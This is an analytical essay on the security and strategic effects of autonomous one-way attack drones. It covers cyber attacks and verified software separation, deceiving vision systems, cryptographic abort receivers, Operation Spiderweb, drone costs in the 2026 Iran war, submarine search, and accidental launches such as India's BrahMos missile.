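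*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick, Fernandez and colleagues, 2018) describes a flight near Mesa, Arizona, in February 2017, when a helicopter flew its course autonomously under cyber attack. The testers began with full administrator rights inside part of the system but couldn't affect the helicopter's safety, according to AcaWiki's summary of the paper. DARPA was confident enough to have two test pilots on board, and they noticed no difference from flying the ordinary version.

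The intruders could still interrupt the quadcopter's camera, according to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017), but they couldn't reach its flight controls or the component that authenticates commands. In 2021, DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to attack the quadcopter, and they failed too, according to Gernot Heiser (2021), one of seL4's developers. Hackers at a conference have much less time than attackers in a war.

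Separation stops a compromised program from interfering with others, but it doesn't ensure that the information they exchange is true. The Little Bird's camera can calculate the coordinates of a point on the ground, and the helicopter will circle that point. If the camera's software supplied false coordinates through a channel it was allowed to use, the microkernel would not block them. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes an attack that threatens drones protected by only the HACMS approach or only software that monitors the drone's behaviour, and proposes combining the two.

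HACMS showed that an attacker who gets into one part of an aircraft can be kept from controlling the rest, but it didn't show that fielded weapons have this protection. Eight years after the Little Bird flight, Collins Aerospace (2025) announced that its team had completed an initial integration of seL4 with the company's mission software for uncrewed aircraft. Armed forces would still have to buy such software and install it in their weapons.

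### Deceiving a weapon's vision

An enemy can fool a weapon that recognises targets with a camera without hacking its software. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre recounts a test in which eight US Marines tried to reach a robot undetected. Its software had learned to recognise people from several days of footage of Marines walking about. All eight succeeded, including two who somersaulted toward it, two who hid under a cardboard box, and one who disguised himself as a fir tree.

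More technical methods also work in experiments. In 2018, American researchers put a few printed stickers on a stop sign and made an image-recognition system classify it as a speed-limit sign. Researchers usually design such patterns for one recognition model, and they may fail against another model or from another angle. An enemy who recovered an unexploded drone with its software intact could design a pattern for its recognition model, which might then fool every drone with the same software.

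There is less evidence from war. In 2023, Russia began laying tyres on the wings of parked bombers. A year later, a technology official at US Central Command said that tyres make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft. That is plausible, but no public test shows that the tyres defeated a particular Ukrainian weapon. Drone footage from Operation Spiderweb showed bombers with tyres on their wings, which the operators evidently still recognised.

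Deception can cause a weapon to overlook its target, which wastes the weapon, or to attack something else, which could kill people nobody meant to attack. The risk of attacking the wrong thing is greater with a weapon that searches for its own target than with one that uses its camera only to confirm a place planners chose.

### What still works without a link?

The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which the Federation of American Scientists summarised when it appeared, lists cyber attacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of unintended engagements. Most of these can affect a weapon that has no control link.

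| Attack | Does it work on a weapon with no link? | What would a link change? |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the video | No, because the weapon sends none | It creates the risk, though encryption removes most of it |
| Sending false commands | No, because nothing receives them | It creates the risk, though authentication makes forgery hard |
| Infecting ground computers | Yes, but only before launch | The attacker could also interfere during the flight |
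| Spoofing satellite navigation | Yes | Operators could correct the course or abort, if they noticed |
| Tampering with software or parts | Yes | Operators could abort, if the tampering hadn't disabled the link |
| Deceiving the seeker | Yes | An operator with live video might see the mistake |

Removing the link therefore prevents two attacks and limits a third. It does nothing against the last three, and it leaves operators unable to correct their effects in flight. Encryption and authentication, both mature technologies, also defend well against the two attacks it prevents, whereas nobody has a general method of making image recognition resist deception.

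The table doesn't show how often each attack happens or how much harm it does. A successful false command could be far worse than a spoofed position, because an attacker who can fly an armed drone might choose whom it hits. But that danger comes from a link that lets people steer the weapon and choose its targets, and recalling a weapon requires much less control than that.

### Frankel's destruct command

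The argument over recall and security is older than drones. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, Frankel (1990) proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union fit their nuclear missiles with a receiver for a destruct command, mainly so that missiles launched by accident or without authorisation could be destroyed in flight. Safety officers could already destroy missiles that strayed during test flights, but no operational nuclear missile had the same equipment.

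He also pointed to a 1971 agreement between the two countries. It required either country, if it launched a nuclear weapon by accident, to immediately make every effort to "render harmless or destroy" the weapon. Nearly two decades later, the United States still had no equipment for doing this to a weapon in flight.

Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's land-based missiles and bombers, had refused such equipment. It feared that the Soviet Union might find a way to blow up all the American missiles in flight, according to a passage by the journalist Eric Schlosser in Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*. A nuclear deterrent works only if the enemy expects the missiles to arrive, so even a small chance of losing all of them at once would be serious.

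Frankel answered this objection by proposing that the destruct command be a random number matching one stored in the missile. An enemy might use an ordinary encrypted message to decipher later ones, but could not use one random number to predict the next. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values. If a missile accepted only 100 attempts, an enemy guessing at random would have about one chance in 43 million of destroying it. Against 1,000 missiles with different codes, the chance of destroying even one would be about one in 43,000.

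Stealing the codes would be easier than guessing them. Frankel suggested changing them regularly, storing them in separate places and splitting some of them so that no single centre held a complete code. He admitted that no arrangement could eliminate the risk of espionage, so he added a second command that would permanently switch off the destruct receiver. Leaders could send it once they had irreversibly decided to attack, which would make a stolen destruct code useless.

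The second command solves much of the espionage problem, but only if it reaches the missiles. An enemy with stolen codes might send the destruct command first or jam the second command. Leaders can avoid this by switching off the receivers before launch, but then they can't recall the missiles in that attack. Frankel also described retired submarine commanders as extremely uncomfortable with the proposal, mainly because extra equipment might make the missiles more complicated and less reliable, a risk that secure codes don't remove.

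He searched archives and interviewed officials but found no official American study of the idea. The armed forces seem to have rejected destruct commands without publishing a detailed comparison of the risks, and perhaps without making one.

Frankel thought cruise missiles were the easier case, and they are also the most similar to modern one-way drones. Cruise missiles can take hours to arrive, and an onboard computer already controls their course. A command could disarm the warhead and send the missile to an uninhabited place such as an ocean. It could also make the missile climb so that it is easier to see.

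### A receiver that accepts only an abort

A one-way drone could carry a still simpler version of Frankel's receiver, one that accepts only an authenticated abort, with no commands to change the target or route or to detonate earlier. An attacker who forged the abort would deprive the drone's operator of the weapon but couldn't send it to a different target.

Modern cryptography removes one weakness of Frankel's design, in which the missile stores the same secret number that is sent to destroy it. If 100 drones shared such a number, an enemy who recovered one drone might be able to stop the other 99. With a *digital signature*, headquarters keeps a secret key for signing orders, and each drone carries only a public key for checking them. Someone who takes a drone apart can then check orders but can't forge them. A common type of signature has 512 binary digits, which the drone would receive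 in about five seconds at 100 digits a second, the slow rate that makes a signal hard to jam. The signed message would also have to identify the mission, so that an enemy couldn't record one abort order and replay it to stop a later attack.

If an enemy jams the abort order, the drone continues to its target, as it would have done without a receiver.

Whether a forger could redirect the weapon depends on how engineers build the receiver. If the receiver feeds messages into the main flight computer, a software flaw might let a malicious message do more than trigger an abort. The HACMS results suggest that verified separation could contain such an intrusion. A separate circuit that can only cut the engine and disarm the warhead would be simpler to check.

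Even then, if the abort cuts the engine, a forger could choose the moment and drop the drone on a town along its route, where it could kill people even with its warhead disarmed. Designers could make the drone fly to a preset empty area instead, as Frankel suggested for cruise missiles, but the abort would then depend on the navigation system and wouldn't help if spoofing had caused the problem. Cutting the engine is more reliable when a drone is lost, while flying to a preset area is better when headquarters has withdrawn an order and the drone is working properly.

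Theft of the secret key is probably a greater risk than forgery. The malware at Creech collected passwords, and the testers in GAO's review got into weapon systems through badly protected accounts. A thief could abort every drone that trusted the stolen key. Headquarters could limit the loss by using different keys for different missions, or by requiring signatures from two separate stations. Two signatures take longer to collect, and the delay could matter a great deal when only three minutes of flight remain.

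A rough calculation shows when abort receivers are worth the risk of misuse. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones on a six-hour flight, and the order has an 11% chance of being withdrawn in that time, as in the earlier model. If jamming lets an abort reach only half of the drones, the receivers would prevent between five and six wrong attacks on average. If there is also a 2% chance that an enemy has stolen the key and uses it, the enemy would stop an average of two sound attacks. The receivers then seem worth having even if a wrong attack is no worse than a lost drone, and it is usually much worse. At a 10% chance of theft, the enemy would stop an average of ten sound attacks, and the answer would depend on how much worse a wrong attack is than a lost drone.

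All these rates are guesses, and the averages don't show that a theft could make the unit lose all 100 drones on the night it needed them most. Strategic Air Command had reason to fear that kind of loss in a nuclear force. The loss is much less serious with cheap drones, many of which the attacker already expects to lose to guns, missiles and jamming. A unit whose drones all turn back can also launch more the next day.

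The receiver also works only if a signal can reach it deep in enemy territory and somebody knows that the attack should stop. It is therefore much more useful for cancelling an order than for stopping a spoofed drone that nobody can see. Within those limits, the risk that an enemy could send the command is a good reason to restrict what the command can do and to guard the key, but not to leave a cheap conventional drone without a receiver.

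## Does autonomy change the strategic balance?

The *strategic balance* is what each side in a rivalry could do to the other's forces, including its nuclear forces. Strategic Air Command refused to fit destruct receivers to its missiles to protect that balance. Attack drones raise the worry that a country with a modest budget might now destroy bombers, radars and bases that it could not reach before.

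Many of these drones are cheap, numerous and long-ranged as well as partly autonomous, so it is easy to mistake the effects of low cost for effects of autonomy. A useful check is to ask whether the outcome would have changed if a person had flown each drone or picked its target.

### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025, small Ukrainian quadcopters attacked Russia's long-range bombers at their bases. Ukraine's security service had hidden the quadcopters in containers on trucks and launched them close to the airfields. According to The Insider's *Caught in the “Spiderweb”* (2025), each drone cost less than $1,000 and the preparations took about a year and a half. The drones reached four bases, including one in the Arctic and one in Siberia. An attack on a fifth, Ukrainka, near the Chinese border, failed because the truck caught fire and exploded on the way.

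Estimates of the damage vary widely. In *June 1, 2025*, the Security Service of Ukraine claims that 117 drones destroyed 41 aircraft and did more than $7 billion of damage. According to DW, Russia's defence ministry admitted only that several aircraft had caught fire and said its forces had repelled most of the attacks. Two American officials quoted in Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025) thought the drones had hit as many as 20 aircraft and destroyed around 10. The Insider compared several independent counts and concluded that 12 to 14 bombers were out of service, at least temporarily. That was up to 15% of the fleet, or about 20% of the bombers fit for combat.

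Operators flew the drones, with onboard guidance ready to take over if the link failed. The security service described this as a mix of AI algorithms and manual intervention, according to Firstpost's *Ukraine releases new footage of daring AI drone strikes* (2025). Nobody seems to have published how many drones needed the fallback. The drones blew up on their targets, however, so the video of the attack must have reached Ukraine over a working link. DeepState, a Ukrainian group of analysts, counted attacks on 25 aircraft in the footage, which suggests that the link lasted for most of the approach in many of the successful attacks. The sample is skewed, though, because the security service chose which clips to release and a drone that lost its link early would have left no video of its final dive.

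Operation Spider's Web would probably still have destroyed several bombers if people had flown every drone without software to fall back on, but no quadcopter could have reached Siberia without the trucks. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) treats the use of cheap drones deep inside Russia as a blueprint for modern warfare. Following that blueprint also requires 18 months of undetected work inside the enemy's country, so the raid is harder to copy than the price of the drones suggests.

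The raid matters for the nuclear balance because these bombers can carry nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts at least seven Tu-95MS heavy bombers among the losses. Before the raid, the Federation of American Scientists estimated that 52 were in service, with "significant uncertainty", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*. A year later, *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) put the number at 45, according to Kyrychevskyi's *Russia's arsenal of medium-range ballistic missiles Oreshnik is beginning to look significant*. The two estimates are consistent with a loss of seven, but the later one may just be the earlier one minus the confirmed losses. Ukraine also claimed to have hit the newer Tu-160, but the Arms Control Association found no imagery of a destroyed one.

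Seven bombers are a small part of Russia's nuclear force. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons* cites a 2025 estimate of 330 land-based intercontinental missiles, 192 missiles on 12 submarines, and 58 strategic bombers, a total of 580 missiles and bombers. Seven is 12% of the bombers but 1.2% of the total, and most of the warheads are on the land-based missiles. If the raid had destroyed all 58 bombers, Russia would still have had 522 missiles. Carnegie notes that Russia made no nuclear response and concludes that such attacks won't provoke one within a local conventional war. One case is weak evidence for that conclusion, especially since this attack barely reduced Russia's ability to retaliate.

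The raid didn't reduce Russia's attacks on Ukraine either. The Insider reports that they grew from an average of about 90 missiles and drones a day in January 2025 to 140 in August, and drones made up 95–97% of the total. Bombers had only ever launched a small share of these weapons.

The raid's clearest lasting effect was that Russia moved many of the bombers to the Far East, about 8,000 kilometres from the war. A Tu-95MS mission that used to take four or five hours of flying now takes about 23. If the reported limit of 200 engine hours a year is right, each aircraft can fly eight or nine such missions a year instead of 40 or more. The bombers nevertheless flew combat missions more often over the summer than before the raid, so Russia seems to have accepted the extra wear, even though it can't easily replace the fleet because it no longer builds the Tu-95MS.

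### Iran's drones in the 2026 war

The 2026 war with Iran tested cheap drones that did not have to be smuggled. The United States and Israel began their attacks on 28 February, and Iran answered with ballistic missiles and thousands of one-way drones. By 2 March, the United Arab Emirates alone had reported 689 drones, 174 ballistic missiles and eight cruise missiles, according to *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, an essay by Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University. They wrote it about a week into the war.

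Defenders shot down most of Iran's drones, but those that got through destroyed American radars, and one attack killed six US service members. Qubit's *A szemünk láttára forgatják fel a drónok a modern hadviselést* (2026), a Hungarian overview of drone warfare, describes missile and drone attacks on an air base in Saudi Arabia that badly damaged an E-3 radar plane and damaged several tankers. Fighters depend on those aircraft to find targets and refuel, so Iran could weaken American air power without defeating fighters in the air. The Week's *A killer robot revolution* also credits the drones with helping Iran win partial control of the Strait of Hormuz, although their effect is hard to separate from that of Iran's missiles.

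Horowitz and Kahn call this kind of warfare "precise mass", the use of cheap, accurate and increasingly autonomous weapons in large numbers. Until recently, a country usually had to choose between a few accurate missiles and many inaccurate shells or rockets. Horowitz and Kahn argue that precise mass gives less powerful states new options, and the Iran war is good evidence for that. Iran seriously damaged bases and cities across the region even though the United States and Israel could attack its airspace.

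The war is much weaker evidence about autonomy. A basic Shahed flies to preset coordinates, as cruise missiles have done for decades, but at a much lower price. A Tomahawk costs $2 million, 40 to 100 times as much as a Shahed, according to figures in an April 2026 essay by Horowitz and Kahn that Asia Times republished. The essay also describes a March attack near Baghdad in which an Iran-backed militia used first-person-view (FPV) drones to hit a parked American helicopter and destroy an air-defence radar. A person steers FPV drones through video goggles, so remotely piloted weapons did similar damage at short range.

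Flying without a pilot helps an attacker launch in large numbers. For 100 remotely piloted drones to arrive together, the attacker needs 100 pilots and 100 video links at the same moment, while 100 Shaheds need none. But a weapon can receive a stop order without a pilot or a video link, so an attacker can overwhelm a defence without giving up recall. The pressure on American and Gulf air defences came from cheap weapons that nobody had to fly, and it would have been much the same if Iran had been able to recall them.

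### What the cost exchange leaves out

Shooting down a cheap drone can cost far more than launching it. The Week puts the price of an Iranian drone at about $35,000 and the price of Patriot and THAAD interceptors, two American missile-defence weapons, at $4 million to $12 million a shot. At those prices, the defender spends between 114 and 343 times as much as the attacker. Cheaper defences can narrow or reverse this gap. Horowitz and Kahn put the cost of a shot from the American Coyote system at $125,000, and the Hoover Institution puts the cost of the Sting, a Ukrainian drone that attacks other drones, at about $3,000.

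| Interceptor | Cost per shot | Cost relative to a $35,000 drone |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the Patriot and THAAD range | $12 million | 343 times |
| Patriot | $4 million | 114 times |
| Coyote | $125,000 | 3.6 times |
| Sting | $3,000 | 0.09 times |

Whether firing an interceptor makes sense depends on what the drone would have hit, which even the worst of these ratios leaves out. Suppose a drone has an 80% chance of hitting its target if nobody intervenes, and an interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping it. Firing then prevents a hit 72% of the time, so a $4 million interceptor pays for itself if the target is worth more than about $5.6 million. That easily justifies protecting a $100 million radar, but not an empty warehouse. The decision should also account for lives, which a comparison of prices ignores.

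The ratio can also make the defender's position look better than it is. Lockheed Martin made only about 600 Patriot interceptors in 2025, according to Horowitz and Kahn, while Russia aims to build up to 1,000 Shahed-type drones a day. If the Emirates had fired one Patriot at each of the 689 drones it reported by 2 March, it would have used more than a year's production in three days. An interceptor used on a drone is also unavailable against ballistic missiles, which Sting can't stop.

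Shortages of interceptors can spread beyond the war that causes them. Horowitz and Kahn warned that the United States might draw on interceptors it keeps in the Indo-Pacific to deter China. On 5 March, Ukraine's president said more Patriot missiles had been used in the Middle East in three days than in Ukraine since 2022. Iran's drones could therefore affect the balance beyond their range by using up weapons that several of America's partners share.

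The drone's cost advantage also depends heavily on how many drones the defence shoots down. Horowitz and Kahn say defenders in Ukraine have often shot down up to 80% of a drone barrage. At that rate the attacker launches five drones for each one that arrives, at a cost of $175,000. A Shahed's warhead weighs roughly 50 kilograms, so each kilogram of warhead that arrives costs $3,500. A $2 million Tomahawk with a 450-kilogram warhead costs about $4,400 per kilogram if every missile gets through, so the drone's advantage is small by this measure. If the defenders shot down 90% of the drones, the drone's cost would double to $7,000 per kilogram and the Tomahawk would be cheaper. Weight is a crude measure, however, since 50 kilograms in the right place can wreck a radar.

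Defences have adapted quickly. Even if a defender needs four Sting interceptors to bring down one $35,000 drone, it spends $12,000. Several Middle Eastern countries are trying to buy Ukrainian interceptors, according to the Hoover Institution. Ukraine also hangs nets over roads to tangle the propellers of short-range drones, and it plans to cover about 4,000 kilometres of key roads by the end of 2026.

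Attackers also adapt. The Week reports that Russia has fitted some Shaheds with jet engines, which gives propeller-driven interceptors less time to catch them but makes each drone more expensive. Small interceptors have a short range, so a defender needs many teams, plus radars or microphones to locate incoming drones. The ratio of attackers' costs to defenders' costs will probably keep rising and falling, so a ratio calculated in March 2026 is a poor guide to the balance a few years later.

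### The contest between hiding and finding

In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) argue that drones are part of the same contest between hiding and finding that has governed air warfare since the 1960s. Radars and missiles have become so effective that an aircraft is in great danger once an enemy finds it. Attackers hide by flying low, jamming radars and sending decoys. Defenders have to find them without exposing themselves, which is difficult because a radar reveals its position when it transmits. Success depends on training and a mix of expensive equipment, whether or not the aircraft has a pilot on board.

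Calcara and colleagues tested the common claims that drones favour the attacker, help weak countries against strong ones, and make close combat unnecessary. They found no support for any of these claims in the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, a region Armenia and Azerbaijan fought over in 2020.

Nagorno-Karabakh is weaker evidence for a drone revolution than it first seems. Azerbaijan used Turkish TB2 drones and Israeli loitering munitions, including Harop, and Armenia lost about a third of its tanks. But Azerbaijan was already the stronger side, and Turkey gave it skilled crews and electronic-warfare units. Its forces used decoys to find Armenian air defences, while Armenian troops often moved in the open in daylight without protection. In the battle for Shusha, fog kept the drones from attacking Armenian armour, and about 400 Azerbaijani special forces soldiers fought through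 the town's streets after a five-day march. Armenia, the weaker side, turned to ballistic missiles as a last resort.

The war in Ukraine supports this argument in the case of large, remotely piloted drones. Lawfare quotes a Ukrainian air force pilot who put the chance that Russian defences would shoot down a Gray Eagle, an American relative of the Predator, at 90%. CNAS found in 2024 that drones had given neither side a decisive edge, partly because each quickly copied the other's innovations. The United States has also copied Iran's Shahed drone and used the copy to attack Iran.

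One-way drones fit the theory less well. Calcara and colleagues studied mainly drones weighing more than 600 kilograms, most of which an air force hopes to get back. A Shahed is slow and easier to shoot down than a Tomahawk, but its users can accept losing four out of five. They rely on numbers instead of concealment, which an air force can't do with a $30 million Reaper. That weakens the claim that drones don't help the attacker or the weaker side, at least until cheap interceptors are common. Spiderweb fits the theory well, because the attackers hid their drones in trucks and the bombers were parked where anyone with satellite pictures could find them.

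Horowitz and Kahn rate drones more highly than Calcara and colleagues do, but they also describe limits. In the April essay they say short-range one-way drones cause 60–70% of front-line casualties in Ukraine, but FPV drones need skilled operators and a continuous link, and those that trail a fibre-optic cable reach only about 20 kilometres. They also think the most powerful countries can benefit from precise mass if they invest in it, in which case Iran's advantage may not last.

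Cheap drones can't replace heavy weapons. In June 2025, seven American B-2 bombers dropped 14 bunker-busting bombs on two Iranian nuclear sites, as Qubit recounts. No number of 50-kilogram warheads would have reached the same depth. The Hoover Institution argues more broadly that a sustained campaign against an enemy's industry still needs aircraft, air bases and carriers. Air bases are also what cheap drones threaten most. In March 2026, nearly a dozen unidentified drones flew over Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, which houses dozens of B-52 bombers, and the base later installed more counter-drone equipment. Nobody attacked the aircraft, but the intrusions show that American bombers are exposed, as Russia's are.

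### The political cost of attacking

A government may also become more willing to attack if it can send machines instead of soldiers. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that autonomous weapons will make it easier to win public support for wars against weaker countries, because fewer of the attacker's own people will die. They also expect more small clashes between countries of similar strength, and think some of these could grow into larger wars.

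Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons could make wars more frequent, because replacing soldiers makes it politically easier to go to war. Their argument applies even if the weapons work as intended and kill no more civilians. If the weapons halved the deaths in each war but led to three times as many wars, total deaths would rise by 50%. Better weapons would make the problem worse, since they could replace more soldiers. The researchers therefore want armies to keep a significant human presence on the battlefield.

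Most of this effect would come from removing soldiers from danger, and remotely piloted drones do that too. *Remote Controlled Restraint* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019) notes that many scholars and policymakers have the same fear about remote weapons in general. For decades, governments have also been able to use cruise missiles such as the Tomahawk to strike from 1,000 kilometres away without risking a pilot. Autonomy adds little to what these missiles already offer for long-range strikes. It would make the biggest difference in jobs that still put people near the fighting, such as holding ground or driving supplies.

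The Iran war is a poor test of the prediction. The United States used crewed bombers as well as drones, so its leaders accepted some risk to their own people from the start. Iran's drones then killed Americans at their bases. A country that attacks with machines can still lose people if its enemy has cheap long-range weapons, which may restore part of the political cost that Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect to disappear. Their prediction is plausible but unconfirmed. Confirming it would require showing that a government started a war it would otherwise have avoided, which is hard because governments rarely have only one reason for going to war.

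### Could autonomous searchers find hidden nuclear missiles?

A nuclear-armed country deters a first strike by making sure it could retaliate afterwards, an ability known as a *secure second strike*. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) trace how this idea came to dominate nuclear policy during the Cold War. Submarines and mobile launchers provide much of this security, because an enemy can't destroy them without finding them.

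Klare (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War*, warns that swarms of autonomous ships and aircraft might one day find submarines. His main example is Sea Hunter, a 132-foot uncrewed ship that the US Navy and DARPA designed to track submarines for months and report their positions to distant operators. By 2019 it had sailed from San Diego to Pearl Harbor and back. Some later ships might also attack submarines.

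Autonomy matters more in an ocean search than in Spiderweb or the Iran war. Crewing hundreds of vessels for months would take thousands of sailors. Radio also barely penetrates seawater, so nobody could steer a submerged drone from far away.

In a simple model of such a search, a submarine is somewhere in a million square kilometres of ocean, and each drone travels at 10 km/h and detects any submarine within five kilometres. One drone then covers 2,400 square kilometres a day. If the drones and submarine move independently, 100 drones have about a 21% chance of finding the submarine within a day, and 1,000 have about a 91% chance.

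The chance of finding a submarine depends as much on the drones' sensors as on the number of drones. If the submarine is so quiet that a drone has to come within one kilometre to detect it, the chance that 1,000 drones will find it falls from 91% to 38%. Software can help pick out a faint sound from the noise, but it can't detect a sound that doesn't reach the microphone.

The attacker would also have to find every submarine. If four are at sea, even a 91% chance of finding each one leaves a 32% chance that at least one stays hidden that day. Russia's 12 submarines carry 192 missiles, an average of 16 each, so one surviving submarine could do catastrophic damage. The attacker would have to keep track of the submarines until it was ready to strike them all together, and the defender would try to stop the drones. It could sink them, jam the radios of those on the surface, use decoys that sound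 like submarines, or keep its submarines in waters it controls.

Mobile launchers on land pose a similar problem over a smaller area. A launcher moving at 40 km/h could be anywhere within about 5,000 square kilometres an hour after a satellite last detected it. That area is roughly 31 of the search boxes planned for LOCAAS. Roads would narrow the search, but tunnels, forests and dummy launchers would make it harder. Ukrainian drones have hit oil refineries deep inside Russia, so cheap drones can get far into a defended country. But refineries don't move, and a drone that searched for hours over a missile base would give air defences much longer to shoot it down.

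No public evidence appears to show that autonomous weapons have found a nuclear-armed submarine on patrol or destroyed a mobile nuclear launcher. Better sensors and cheaper drones could still make hiding harder over time. A country that feared this could deploy more missiles on submarines or mobile launchers, so that an enemy had more of them to find. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 and no longer restricts such a buildup.

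## Does the loss of recall make a crisis harder to control?

*Crisis stability* means that neither side gains by striking first and errors don't push either side into striking. A weapon that nobody can recall could undermine it by crossing a border by mistake, or by flying on after the government that launched it has changed its mind. Missiles and drones have strayed into other countries several times in recent years. Public cases of a government that launched a long-range weapon in a crisis and then wanted to recall it are much harder to find, so the evidence on that danger comes mostly from theory and wargames.

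### The missile India fired into Pakistan

On the evening of 9 March 2022, the Indian Air Force accidentally fired a missile that landed in Pakistan. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) concluded from its debris, speed and range that it was very likely a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. The air force later confirmed this in court.

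Pakistani radar operators picked up the missile at 18:43:43 local time, when it was near Sirsa, 104 kilometres inside India. They reported that it flew south-west at two and a half to three times the speed of sound, turned north-west after 70 or 80 kilometres, and crossed the border at 18:46:45. It crashed near Mian Channu at 18:50:29, after flying 124 kilometres over Pakistan. It damaged civilian property but hurt nobody, and Pakistan's military said it was unarmed. Dawn (2022) reports that the military complained the missile had also endangered several airliners.

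Pakistan had three minutes and two seconds between detecting the missile and seeing it cross the border. Its account of the flight may also be wrong in places. Indian officials said the missile was launched near Ambala, about 175 kilometres from where Pakistan first detected it, and disputed the flight path that Pakistan published. Pakistan's figures are also hard to reconcile. Covering 124 kilometres in 224 seconds gives an average of about 550 metres a second, well below the reported speed, so either the missile slowed down or some of the figures are wrong. At a time of greater tension, an incorrect track could have led Pakistan to misjudge the missile's target.

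India didn't use its military hotline to warn Pakistan, according to Pakistani officials, and said nothing in public for two days. The Arms Control Association's *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (2022) quotes India's eventual statement, in which it blamed "a technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. Pakistan didn't try to shoot the missile down, and its officials explained that different procedures apply in peacetime. According to Indian press reports cited by the Federation of American Scientists, Pakistan's air force grounded all military and civilian aircraft for nearly six hours and kept front-line bases on alert until 14 March.

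India later changed its explanation. An inquiry found that three officers had departed from standard procedure, and the air force dismissed them in August (Kadidal, 2022). In a court filing reported by Samaa TV, the air force said a convoy commander had moved a loaded launcher without making sure that the missiles' "combat connectors" were unplugged. That doesn't fully explain the launch, because Indian defence sources had said that firing a BrahMos also requires bypassing mechanical and software locks and entering launch codes. One of the officers, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, is contesting his dismissal and says the air force's account is misleading and conceals facts (The Week, *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan*, 2024).

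Nobody could stop the missile after launch, and the Federation of American Scientists found no sign that the BrahMos has a self-destruct mechanism. Recall could have made a large difference, because people at the launcher would have known within seconds that a missile had gone without an order. They would not have had to interpret a picture or find the weapon. At the reported speed, the missile took three or four minutes to get from Ambala to Sirsa and three more to reach the border. A destruct command sent during those six or seven minutes over India would have dropped the wreckage on Indian soil.

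India was also lucky in where the missile went. Indian defence sources said that it followed the path it would take in a conflict, but that "certain factors" had kept any target already programmed into it out of danger. The Federation of American Scientists infers that the missile may have carried wartime waypoints but no final target, which would explain why it came down far from any important site. According to The Wire, India's government later told the Delhi High Court that the accident "could have led to a situation of war". The government was arguing against Sharma, so it had a reason to stress how serious his alleged mistake was.

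### Drones over Croatia, Latvia and Poland

On 10 March 2022, the day after the BrahMos launch, a Tu-141 drone flew out of Ukraine and crashed near a student dormitory in Zagreb. The Tu-141 is a Soviet reconnaissance jet that weighs about six tonnes, follows a route its crew programs before launch, and normally lands by parachute. It flew for about three minutes over Romania, 40 over Hungary and seven over Croatia. The crash damaged parked cars but injured nobody. Croatian investigators reported traces of explosives, which suggests that somebody had turned the drone into a crude cruise missile. Russia and Ukraine both denied launching it.

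The drone was over NATO territory for 50 minutes, which would have been long enough to send an abort command. NATO radars tracked it, but its owner, across the border, may not have known it had flown so far west. For recall to work, a NATO government would have had to tell the owner where the drone was, and the owner would have had to admit it was theirs. A timer that shut down the engine at the end of the planned flight would not have required either step.

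In September 2024, a Shahed-type drone with a live warhead crossed from Belarus into Latvia and crashed in the countryside, where Latvian soldiers disarmed it. On the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland over roughly seven hours. Many were Gerberas, cheap decoys that resemble the Shahed. Polish and Dutch fighter jets shot down several of the drones, and Poland closed four airports and called for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty.

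Polish ministers called the incursion deliberate. Russia said it had not planned to attack anything in Poland, and Belarus said jamming had thrown the drones off course. If the drones had strayed, operators with a working link would have had plenty of time over the seven hours to notice and turn them back or bring them down. Russia would not have used the link to stop the drones if it had sent them on purpose.

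A recall function would still have helped other governments interpret what they saw. If NATO had known that every drone carried a working receiver, Russia's failure to stop them would have been strong evidence of intent. When drones have no receiver, a deliberate probe looks much like a navigation failure, so a government can test its neighbour's defences and then deny it. That ambiguity can also help calm a crisis, because the neighbour can accept the denial and avoid having to retaliate.

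### The Reaper that its own side shot down

A remotely piloted drone can also head for a border, but its owner has more ways to stop it. On 13 September 2009, an armed Reaper stopped responding to its crew over Afghanistan and flew toward Tajikistan. Before the Reaper left Afghan airspace, an American F-15E fighter hit its engine with a missile. The satellite link then returned, and the crew steered the gliding aircraft into a mountainside.

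The crew could no longer recall the Reaper by radio, so the Air Force stopped it by force. This worked because a Reaper is slow enough for a fighter to catch and the Air Force knew where it was. The same method could stop a Shahed-type drone over friendly territory, though not dozens at once, and a fighter has almost no chance of catching a BrahMos. Slow drones therefore remain a hazard in the air for longer, but they are easier to intercept if somebody is tracking them.

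### Why a bomber can send a message

Governments sometimes use weapons to show an enemy what they might do next. Bombers suit this because they can fly toward an enemy and then turn around. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US Air Force kept about one in eight of its long-range bombers in the air. In October 1969, President Richard Nixon sent nuclear-armed B-52s toward the Soviet Union to pressure its leaders over the Vietnam War, though there is little evidence that this changed Soviet policy.

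These flights followed a procedure called *positive control*. A crew flew to a point outside Soviet territory and turned back unless it received a coded order to attack, so a bomber with a broken radio would have gone home. By contrast, a one-way drone without a link attacks unless it malfunctions.

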